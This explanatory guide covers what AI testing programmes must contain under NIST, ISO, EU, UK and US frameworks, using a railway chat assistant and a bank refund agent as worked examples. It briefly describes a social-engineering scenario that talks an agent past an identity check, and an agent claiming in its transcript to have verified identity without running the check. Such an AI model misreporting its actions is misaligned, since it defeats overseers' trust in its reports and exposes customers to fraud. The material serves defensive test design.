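# What an AI testing programme must contain: the minimum set by risk-management frameworks

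## What an AI testing programme is, and the terms the frameworks use

An AI testing programme is the standing arrangement of people, procedures, tests, records and decision rules by which an organisation checks the AI it builds or uses. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have issued many frameworks, standards, codes and laws that call for testing, and each expects some minimum, its baseline. None of them lists everything a sound programme needs, and they do not all use the same words for the same things. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, groups the work under the initials TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. (Some US government pages, NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* among them, now write "SI", for "super intelligence", where they used to write "AI".)

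### A single test and a programme

Suppose a railway company wants a chat assistant on its website to answer passengers' questions about refunds. Before the launch, an engineer types in 50 questions and gets 46 good answers. That is a test, but it leaves several questions unanswered. Who picked the questions, and do they resemble what passengers ask? Is 46 enough? If it isn't, who has the authority to delay the launch? Will anyone run the questions again when the refund rules change?

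A testing programme settles these matters in advance and continues to do so for as long as the assistant is in use. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a standard that the agency means to propose internationally, describes what an organisation must have in place. The organisation must set objectives, turn them into things it can measure (NIST's word is "operationalize"), and establish processes repeatable enough to give reliable results over many assessments. NIST also includes a budget, documentation, a way of responding to findings, and assessors with enough resources and independence to do the job.

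### The model and the system

The railway company probably licensed the language model inside its assistant rather than building it. The model is the trained component, which takes in text and produces text. The system consists of the model, the instructions the company wrote for it, the link to the ticket database, the filter that blocks abusive messages, the chat window and the passengers who type into it.

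Confusing the model with the system can invalidate a test. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess its system's security but examines only the model. Its findings would leave out the infrastructure, and so would not reflect the security of the system. The railway's model might never reveal personal data in the laboratory and still be connected to a badly protected ticket database.

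The developer and the customer also know different things about a model. The developer understands how it was made but seldom knows what resellers and customers will do with it, while the customer knows the purpose but lacks the technical insight. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) adds that the organisation deploying a model may not realise that its use carries risks the developer never considered. Each therefore has to do testing that the other cannot. The developer's test results, however good, cannot show whether the assistant works for the railway company's passengers, and the company cannot rely on studying the model instead, since it may have no access to the training data.

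### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

In its outline, NIST uses evaluation as the broad term in TEVV. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods of evaluation. The terms don't name four successive steps, as the order of the letters might suggest.

An *evaluation* determines whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. It can use numbers, judgement or both, but the evaluator must define and document the criteria and the method. The railway company carries out an evaluation when it compares three suppliers' assistants for accuracy, price and ease of use and writes down how it compared them. An executive who tries one of them for ten minutes and likes it has not evaluated it in this sense, because the executive has not defined or documented any criteria or method.

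To *verify* the assistant is to check that it meets the specification its builders worked from. For example, the contract might require a reply within three seconds, a quotation from the current refund rules, and a transfer to a member of staff whenever a passenger asks for one. The supplier can check each of these without involving passengers.

To *validate* it is to check that it meets the needs of its intended use. NIST takes its wording for both goals from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, and points out that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the people the system is for. The railway company wants stranded passengers to get the money it owes them. An assistant could meet every requirement in the contract and still fail at this if it quotes the correct rule within three seconds but in legal language that passengers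 can't follow, so they give up their claims. The fault would then be in the specification, so checking the assistant against that specification would not reveal it.

NIST uses *testing* more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. For example, the railway company might put 500 past questions to the assistant and count how many replies match answers its staff agreed beforehand, or simulate two thousand passengers writing in the same minute after a storm. The 500 questions could serve verification if the contract names a required score, and could also contribute to validation because real passengers asked them. Other methods can serve either goal too, such as a lawyer's review of the assistant's instructions or a researcher's interviews with people who tried to claim.

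Other official work also treats testing as only part of evaluation. NIST has draft guidelines on automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), but says on the page presenting them that such evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats automated evaluation of models as one subset of a broad field. In a pilot evaluation called ARIA, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red teaming (in which people deliberately try to make a system fail) and field testing. The evaluators then drew on expert judgements and the impressions of the people who had tried the systems.

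None of this vocabulary is final. NIST labels its 2025 definitions a "current understanding", and when it called for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building tailored assessments, it first asked about the meaning of the four terms. NIST's own usage has also changed. Its 2023 framework recommends that the people who verify and validate be different from those who test and evaluate. This treats the terms as two pairs of separate jobs, which fits awkwardly with a scheme in which verification is itself an evaluation. The term "red teaming" is even less settled. According to the outline, some of its common uses in AI conflict with one another and with its use in other fields. Because usage varies, it helps to find out what a company did when it says it "validated" its model.

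### Why ordinary software testing does not simply carry over

The railway company's old refund calculator is easy to test because it has properties the company can't rely on in its chat assistant. Its specification gives the right output for every input, such as a £20 refund for an hour's delay on a £40 ticket. The same input always produces the same output. Engineers can check the fare lookup, the date arithmetic and the payment step separately, then check that they work together. A test that passes today will pass next year unless somebody changes the program or something it depends on.

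Language models usually choose each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different replies. If the assistant misstates a rule one time in twenty, ten test runs will still show no errors about 60% of the time. NIST writes in the outline that evaluators will therefore often have to rely on probabilistic findings, and that they will probably never be completely certain about some characteristics of systems built on large language models. Engineers can sometimes use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for critical software, but NIST considers this generally unachievable for large models.

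A proof would also need a full specification, which often doesn't exist. The railway company may want the assistant to "treat a distressed passenger helpfully", but nobody can write out the correct reply to every message such a passenger might send. NIST accepts that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria, and that TEVV may never fully settle some heavily debated matters, such as certain questions of ethical behaviour. Evaluators usually measure something related instead. The company could count a conversation as helpful when the passenger does not write again within the hour. This measure is easy to apply and gives consistent results, but it also counts passengers who gave up as successes. NIST describes the general trade-off: a thinner concept can make a measurement more reliable, but the evaluator learns less from it, which makes it less valid. The company could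 instead leave "helpful" undefined and survey passengers, but this would take more money and time and lose some precision.

Engineers manage complicated software by testing small units and then their integration. NIST says that methods relying on this kind of decomposition are often difficult to apply to AI systems or need adapting. A large model has what the 2023 framework calls "billions or even trillions of decision points", and engineers can't isolate the part that handles refunds and test it alone. The training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Because the model's behaviour is hard to predict, so is its effect on the systems the company connects to it, and passengers also influence what happens. There are soon more combinations worth testing than the company has the budget to test. The railway company can still test its ticket lookup and payment step as it did before,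 but it can't conclude from those separate results that the assistant works.

Evaluation results also go out of date. NIST thinks this is especially true for AI, because a system's surroundings can change in ways that disrupt the statistics a model relies on, and because some systems keep learning after release. For example, if a strike begins and passengers send the assistant kinds of questions that were rare in the test set, last month's score no longer describes its performance, even if the code hasn't changed. TEVV plans may therefore need to include continuous evaluation, or evaluation at regular intervals.

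NIST identified these limitations by reasoning about how AI systems work and did not measure how much each one matters. They affect some kinds of AI more than others. NIST describes supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, as relatively mature, with many established methods. For example, a model that reads ticket numbers from photographs has one correct output for each photograph, so its developers can score it much as they would score other software. The limitations are most serious for general-purpose language models in open conversation. NIST notes that many experts evaluate these models with methods from psychology, anthropology and other social sciences, which have long studied subjects that behave variably and are hard to break into parts. Those methods usually give less precise answers, and evaluators have to adapt them because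 the needs and concepts of AI testing only partly match those of the social sciences.

### Where testing sits in risk management

An organisation that cannot test everything must decide what to test most thoroughly. A risk-management framework is a published procedure for making such decisions. The organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious it is, treats the risks that matter, and monitors what remains. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework defines risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences.

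For the railway company, the assistant might refuse refunds that passengers are owed, promise refunds they are not owed, or show one passenger another's booking. Wrong refusals could be common and cost £20 each, while a leaked booking might happen once in 100,000 conversations but tell a stalker which train a passenger will be on. NIST lists four possible responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The company could mitigate the risk of false promises by having staff approve every refund over £50, and avoid the risk of leaks by not connecting the assistant to the booking records. Residual risk is the risk that remains after such measures, and NIST wants organisations to document it.

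Testing helps to estimate how often things go wrong and shows whether a risk treatment works. It cannot determine the organisation's risk tolerance, which is how much risk the organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST deliberately does not prescribe a risk tolerance.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the framework, arranges the whole of this work under four functions.

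| Function | What the organisation does | At the railway company |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and accountability for AI risk | Names the manager who can stop the launch and gives the testers a budget |
| Map | Establishes the purpose, the setting, the people affected and the risks | Finds out who will use the assistant, including passengers who read little English |
| Measure | Analyses, tests and tracks the risks it has mapped | Runs the 500 questions, interviews passengers, tries to extract other people's bookings |
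| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and decides whether to proceed | Delays the launch until a leak is closed and plans how to switch the assistant off |

Testing belongs to the measure function, under which NIST calls for tests before deployment and regularly during operation. A testing programme also involves the other three functions: govern, map and manage. Under govern, NIST expects practices that make testing possible and identify incidents. Under map, it expects the organisation to consider test design early, including construct validation, which means checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Under manage, the organisation decides whether development or deployment should go ahead, and testing needs a route to that decision to count as a programme. NIST does not intend the functions as a checklist or a fixed sequence, though it expects most organisations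 to set up govern first, continue with map, and then move back and forth between functions.

Measure requires the organisation to evaluate how well its own metrics and TEVV processes work. It also requires the organisation to document the risks that it will not or cannot measure, which is easy to skip. NIST notes in the framework that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. If the railway company has no good way to find out whether the assistant's manner discourages people from claiming, it should still list that risk and record that it has not been measured.

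NIST also spreads TEVV over the life of a system. During design, TEVV means checking assumptions about the data and the intended setting. During development, the builders validate the model. At deployment, the organisation validates the whole system where it will run. During operation, staff monitor the system, track errors and incidents, and recalibrate. The railway company's supplier will have done most of the work on the model before the company signs a contract. But some of the design checks fall to the company, such as whether passengers with a cancelled train and a phone low on battery would use a chat assistant, and the company can do these before there is a system to run.

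## Which documents set the minimum, and how binding each is

Several documents bear on the railway company's refund assistant, and some are more binding than others. NIST's framework is voluntary. A large customer might ask for a certificate under an international standard before signing a contract. If the company later uses AI to sort job applications in Europe, it will be subject to a law with fines. The developer of the underlying model may have promised the White House that it will hire an auditor. A document's wording is a poor guide to how binding it is. Some texts full of the word "shall" bind only those who choose to adopt them, while California enforces a law that leaves almost every detail of testing to the developer.

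### Outcome statements and profiles

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The framework is voluntary, and most of it is a list of 72 outcomes, grouped under four functions, that an organisation should achieve. One outcome is that the organisation has shown a system to be valid and reliable before deploying it. NIST does not specify how many questions an organisation must put to an AI assistant to show this, or how many wrong answers would be too many. NIST suggests ways to reach each outcome in a separate online playbook, and an organisation can use as many or as few of them as it likes.

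In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework's references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change, but did not ask for changes to testing. When NIST announced a draft evaluation method in August 2026, it still cited the framework as the text that calls for TEVV.

The framework's outcomes are general because they have to fit every kind of AI, so NIST supplements them with profiles, which apply the same outcomes to one technology or sector. Its generative AI profile, NIST AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 and is also voluntary. The profile identifies twelve risks that generative models create or make worse, such as confabulation, in which a model states something false with confidence. It then attaches more than 200 suggested actions to the framework's outcomes. For the railway company, this brings "valid and reliable" closer to a task, such as checking whether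 the assistant invents refund rules.

A voluntary document can gain legal weight when a law refers to it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the generative AI profile. The profile consists of 200 optional suggestions, so a court would have to decide what counts as substantial compliance.

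The British government has similar guidance for its own departments, agencies and other public bodies that build or buy AI. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework from the government's cross-departmental testing community, is meant to help establish "a minimum baseline" for AI that affects the public. It is not intended as a checklist, and departments may adapt it. It lists 21 quality attributes, from fairness to portability, and marks the project phases at which a team should consider each. Its sample results, such as a validation accuracy of 92% against a target of 90%, are only illustrations, and each department chooses its own targets. The framework leaves existing legal duties in place, and departments should add to it as they learn.

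Unlike NIST, the British document uses "testing" for checks on the whole system and "evaluation" for checks on the model inside it. A British team that has "evaluated" a chatbot may therefore have checked only the model.

### Standards written by consensus

Committees of experts from companies, governments and universities write consensus standards, negotiating the wording until no important objection remains. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, jointly issue the main international standards on AI. Nobody has to adopt such a standard, but once an organisation claims to conform to it, an auditor can check whether the organisation meets each requirement, which the standard marks with the word "shall".

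ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Independent certifiers can audit that system. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on defining and documenting how the organisation verifies and validates its AI. An organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing. A certificate would confirm that the railway company has an orderly way of managing AI, but not that its assistant had passed any particular test.

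ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO, 2025), a technical specification published in November 2025, deals with testing itself. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard, and ISO generally uses the label for subjects on which it expects methods to keep developing. This one contains requirements and guidance for applying ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI systems. Testers first identify the system's risks, then use them to select suitable techniques. Where the older series already covers a technique, the specification adds detail on using it with AI, so a team that follows the series can build on its existing practice.

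Reaching consensus can take years. NIST is trying to shorten the process with "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it prepares before a standards body begins work. It collects suggestions on topics, publishes a concept paper, turns the responses into a first draft, revises it over further rounds of comment, and submits the result to a standards body. The 2025 outline on TEVV is part of this project. It was still an outline at the end of July 2026, while a companion on documentation had reached a full public draft. Even a finished zero draft will only be a proposal, which NIST expects standards bodies will probably change.

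NIST is also drafting its own guidelines. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments on the draft AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. The draft is for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents, and its recommendations follow the order of their work: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running them, then analysing and reporting the results. The comment period for AI 200-2, the draft of the four-stage TEVV-Athlon method, ended on 6 October. Both drafts are voluntary and don't require anyone to test, but they are more procedural than the 2023 framework and useful to an evaluator who has already decided to test.

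### European law, and the texts that show compliance with it

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. Its strictest rules for systems apply to uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples, including safety components in transport, exam scoring, CV-sorting software and credit scoring. The refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but software that ranks applicants for train drivers' jobs is, and so is an AI component whose failure could cause a collision.

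The Act's rules are binding and mostly procedural. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand, and must judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. The thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose, but the Act gives no figures. *Article 17* requires the provider to run a quality management system with written test procedures, a stated test frequency, record-keeping and assigned responsibilities. Small providers may run a simpler quality system as long as they keep the rigour needed to comply.

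None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation adopted in mid-2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

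A shortage of standards was one reason for the delay. In the EU, a *harmonised standard* is a consensus standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes its reference, the authorities presume that a provider who conforms to the standard complies with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management systems, in October 2026. The rest are still under development, according to the Parliament's briefing.

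An earlier draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, shows what such a standard adds to a law. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, describes how the draft turns Article 17 into specific controls that an organisation can carry out and an auditor can check. For example, Article 17 requires a provider to have test procedures, and the standard is meant to specify what evidence would show that the provider has them.

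*Article 55* of the Act is binding on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through society. These providers must evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing such as red teaming. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later by demanding information, access to models or recalls. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

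No harmonised standard exists for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by working groups with independent experts as chairs, serves in its place. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns Article 55 into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. The code offers less protection than a harmonised standard would, because following it does not create a presumption of conformity. Its drafters acknowledge that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

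The chapter requires both outcomes and procedures. Signatories must keep systemic risk acceptable, and they must also write a safety framework, evaluate the model, compare the results with criteria they have justified, and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before release. These commitments cover only models, so a railway company that builds an assistant on a licensed model does not take them on.

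### American rules and promises

The United States has no general federal law on AI testing, but federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued it in April 2025 to replace M-24-10 from the previous year. The memorandum does not bind private companies, although a supplier may have to provide test results to win a contract. It sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety.

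Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use. They must also write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, and monitor the system afterwards. An agency without access to a supplier's model must test it another way, for example by sending queries and observing the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. They must stop using a high-impact system that falls short, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

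California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how they use outside assessors, and how they consider the results when deciding on release. Each company chooses most of its framework's content but must then follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

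New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act drops the prohibition and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

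The newest document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding and its text leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law. Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

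The accord contained no dates. The government's AI task force began work in October by telling the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to agree deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

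The commitment on board oversight is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything.

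### How much a baseline should prescribe

NIST favours flexible baselines. It argues in its announcement of AI 200-2 that organisations need ways of measuring that they can adapt to their own needs, because AI applications differ so much. In its announcement of AI 800-2, NIST adds that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". If a regulator wrote one of today's methods into a rule, everyone might have to keep using it after researchers had found its faults. NIST has therefore decided that the TEVV zero draft will not focus on specific methods.

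The history of the AI Act gives this some support. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the first high-risk rules will apply in December 2027. A test method fixed in the proposal would have been six years old before anyone had to use it, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models in the meantime. The missed deadlines for standards are weaker evidence, because they indicate that experts are slow to agree on details but not that the details would do harm.

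A weak testing programme can satisfy flexible text. Suppose the railway company asks its assistant 50 refund questions, finds no errors and records that the system is valid and reliable. A competitor asks 1,500 questions, also finds no errors and records the same conclusion. Even if both samples resemble what passengers ask, the first result is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 6%, and the second with one as high as about 0.2%. Both programmes can satisfy the outcome statement, so a customer who reads only that each company follows NIST's framework cannot tell which has the stronger evidence.

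A rule requiring 1,500 questions would expose the difference in this case but make little sense in others. The British framework contrasts an assistant that corrects typing errors with an AI that diagnoses medical conditions. Asking 1,500 questions might waste money on the typing assistant and be far too few for the diagnostic system if the dangerous cases are rare. A fixed number would also give companies a reason to stop once they reached it.

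Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls European law's requirements for high-risk systems excessive. She considers the 2026 amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks they only gave Brussels more time. Because she objects to the size of the burden, looser wording would not necessarily answer her criticism. A vague duty may cost a small company more than a precise one, since the company has to pay a lawyer to find out what would satisfy it.

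The code of practice for general-purpose models is a compromise between the two approaches. It lets developers choose their tests but requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so the minimum rises as the field improves. Its precise figures govern how the programme is run. For instance, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to reassess their safety framework at least every twelve months, and to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the report to the AI Office. Such rules are less likely to go out of date than a named benchmark. Developers still define their own levels of risk, but must explain in writing why a model that stays within those levels is acceptably safe.

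How much freedom a baseline can safely allow seems to depend on who reads the developer's explanation of its choices. A developer that sets itself an easy target under the code has to defend that target to an office with enforcement powers. NIST's framework does not require an organisation to show its reasoning to anyone outside, so the same freedom is riskier. California's law falls in between. The public can read a company's own framework and the state can punish the company for breaking it, but the law sets no standard that would let officials reject a framework as too weak.

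### The components they have in common

The table compares the documents on eight components of a testing programme. "Required" means anyone who is bound by the document, has signed it or claims to conform to it must include the component. For California and New York, it means the developer must publish how it handles the component and then do what it published. "Absent" means the text has no explicit provision for the component. The table omits NIST's drafts, which may still change, and ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, which applies an existing series on software testing rather than setting out a whole programme.

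| Document | Risk-based scope | Justified methods | Sound measurement | Acceptance criteria fixed in advance | Independence and competence | Records | Monitoring and retesting | Authority to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
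| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required for some systems | Required | Required | Required |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Required |
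| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Required | Required | Required | Absent |
| UK cross-government framework | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| White House accord | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Required | Absent |

The word "required" can cover demands of very different strength. ISO/IEC 42001 has it in every column, but an organisation can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies doing so. Its independence rules apply to auditors of the management system, and the people who test the AI may belong to the team that built it. Its entry under "Authority to stop a release" refers to a control under which the organisation makes sure that a system meets its requirements before deployment. Under the AI Act, most providers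 of high-risk systems in the Annex III categories may assess their own compliance. For some biometric systems, the Annex VII procedure applies instead, and an outside body examines the technical documentation and the quality system for design, development and testing.

Risk-based scope and monitoring appear in every row. Records appear in all but the accord, and every document provides for some independent scrutiny, although the AI Act requires it only for certain systems. These four components come closest to a common minimum. Most of the documents also cover justified methods, sound measurement, acceptance criteria fixed in advance and the authority to stop a release, but each of these is missing from the accord and one other row. A signatory to the accord could therefore test for the right risks, employ an auditor and monitor its models continuously without deciding in advance which test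 results would oblige it to withhold a model.

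## Deciding what to test, and by which methods

The documents compared above all tie the scope of testing to risk, largely because nobody can test everything. The US Department of Defense's *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025) tells government test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter their outputs. Planners therefore list the risks, write scenarios of how each could happen, pick a property to measure, define it, select a method, and record what they will leave untested.

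The railway company's assistant mostly answers questions. A bank's customer-service agent is a better example for planning, because it can also move money. Suppose the bank builds its agent on a licensed language model and connects it to customer records, a payment service, and an identity check that texts a one-time code to the customer's phone. The agent handles 50,000 conversations a month. It can refund charges of up to $200 to whichever account the customer names, and it passes unusual requests to human reviewers. The bank's rule is that nobody gets a refund before passing the identity check, and its main worry is that the agent will pay someone who hasn't passed it.

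### From a list of risks to scenarios

Under the map function of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, an organisation first documents the system's purpose, its users and their expectations, the laws that apply, and the assumptions behind all of this. It then records how likely and how large each possible impact is, using past experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team that built the system.

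The EU code of practice (Samwald et al.) sets a more fixed procedure for developers of the most capable models. Commitment 2 requires signatories to list candidate risks, drawing on sources such as incidents and near misses, and then to analyse the nature and origin of each. Signatories must include four risks whatever their analysis finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

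The risk-based technical specification *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025) also covers risks from developing and maintaining a system, so the bank should ask what could go wrong when an engineer updates the refund rules.

The code does not apply to the bank, which has not developed a general-purpose model, but the bank can borrow the procedure. Its list might begin like this:

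| Risk | Harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays someone whose identity it has not checked | The customer or the bank loses up to $200 each time, and a fraudster can repeat a trick that works | High |
| The agent shows a customer's account details to someone else | The customer loses privacy, and the details help with later fraud | High |
| The agent refuses a refund that the bank owes | The customer loses up to $200 | Medium |
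| The agent misstates a fee or a deadline for complaints | The customer pays too much or complains too late | Medium |
| Customers who can't receive text messages can't pass the identity check | These customers can't get refunds through the agent | Medium |
| Customers get used to typing security codes into chat windows | Scammers who run fake chat windows find it easier to steal codes | Unknown |

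An entry like "pays someone whose identity it has not checked" is still too general to test. Testers need a scenario, which describes who does what, and in what order, before the harm occurs. Samwald and colleagues require scenarios for every risk that a developer identifies, but let the developer decide how many to write and in how much detail. The bank writes two for its main worry:

- **The stranded traveller.** A fraudster has bought a customer's name, date of birth and card number from a data leak. The fraudster tells the agent that a thief took their phone abroad, so they can't receive the code, and offers the personal details instead. The agent accepts them and pays $180 into an account that the fraudster opened last week.
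- **The silent timeout.** The identity service stops responding. The software that connects it to the agent turns the missing reply into an empty message, and the agent carries on as if the customer had passed. It pays everyone who asks for a refund until the service recovers.

The stranded traveller succeeds only if a sad story persuades the model. The timeout can happen without an attacker, and the model may never have seen an instruction about empty messages.

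Writing good scenarios takes information that no test of the model can provide. Measure 3.1 of the code requires developers to gather it, and Samwald and colleagues suggest getting it from literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and interviews with lay people. At the bank, for example, the fraud department already knows which excuses callers use. Measure 3.2 requires developers to use this information when designing the evaluations. Measure 3.3 adds risk modelling, which builds on the scenarios to work out how the model could lead to the harm.

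The bank can make a rough estimate on paper. If one in ten of its roughly 70 conversations an hour includes a refund request, a two-hour outage of the identity service would affect about 14 requests and cost at most $2,800. A fraudster who finds wording that works could use it in 500 conversations and take $100,000. The inputs are guesses, but the gap is wide enough to justify spending more of the test budget on deception than on outages. The estimate also shows what the bank needs to find out, such as how long outages usually last.

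### From a scenario to something measurable

The next step is to choose which property the test will measure. NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI are a useful starting list. They include safety, security, reliability, transparency, privacy and fairness. The stranded traveller is mainly a threat to security, and the timeout is mainly a failure of reliability. NIST wants organisations to balance the characteristics according to how they use the system. An agent that turned away everyone without a phone would be more secure but unfair to customers who really had been robbed.

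Security is a *construct*, which *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on combining different measurements of AI, defines as an abstract concept that someone chooses or creates to explain a phenomenon. Testers cannot read security directly from a log, so to measure it they need an operational definition, a statement of exactly what they will observe and how they will count it. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the resulting number reflects the concept. NIST's map function includes documenting how the organisation has checked construct validity, along with its experimental design and selection of data. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts more than two million public models, asked NIST to cover construct validity in the planned TEVV standard.

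The bank could define an unverified payment as any payment instruction the agent sends without an earlier successful identity check for the same customer in the same conversation. Testers can count these from the logs of the identity and payment services. The transcript is unreliable for this because the agent may write "Thank you, I have confirmed your identity" without having run the check.

This definition is clear, but it misses part of the risk. A thief who has the customer's phone will pass the identity check, and so will a stranger to whom the phone company has reassigned the customer's old number. In both cases the bank pays the wrong person and the count stays at zero. The count is a good measure of whether the agent follows the identity rule, but a poor measure of whether refunds reach the right people. The bank can still use it, provided the bank claims only that the agent follows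 the rule.

An agent that refuses every refund would also score zero. NIST avoided this problem in ARIA, its 2025 pilot evaluation. Each application's guardrails specified what it could tell users and what it had to withhold. NIST counted a violation if the application released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. In NIST's example results, based on the answers of people who tried it, the application had a risk score of 0 out of 10 for spoilers, the best possible, but 5 out of 10 on each of three questions that a test for spoilers alone would have missed: whether its information was helpful, complete and satisfying.

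People may be unable to apply a definition even when it is written down. NIST's annotators read ARIA conversations and recorded whether the application had violated a guardrail. Before calibration, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 (15%) of the 741 cases where they reached that question. The bank can avoid this difficulty for payments because it has logs, but it will have the same problem if it wants to know whether the agent explained a refund rule clearly.

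With a scenario, a property and a definition, the bank can write its test objective:

> The test should estimate how often the complete agent, connected to its identity and payment services, sends a payment instruction without a successful identity check for that customer in the same conversation. It should report this rate separately for ordinary requests, attempts to talk the agent out of the check, and periods when the identity service is slow or unavailable. It should also report how often the agent refuses a valid refund to a customer who has passed the check.

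The objective does not include a limit on unverified payments. The bank has to set that limit, called an acceptance criterion, separately before it runs the test.

### What each method can and cannot show

NIST's outcome MEASURE 1.1 calls for organisations to choose methods and metrics for the risks they have mapped, starting with the most significant. The EU code requires methods that suit both the model and the risk. No single method would meet the bank's objective, because each produces a different kind of evidence.

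| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Whether data are accurate, current and representative | How the system will behave | Find out how many customers' phone numbers are out of date |
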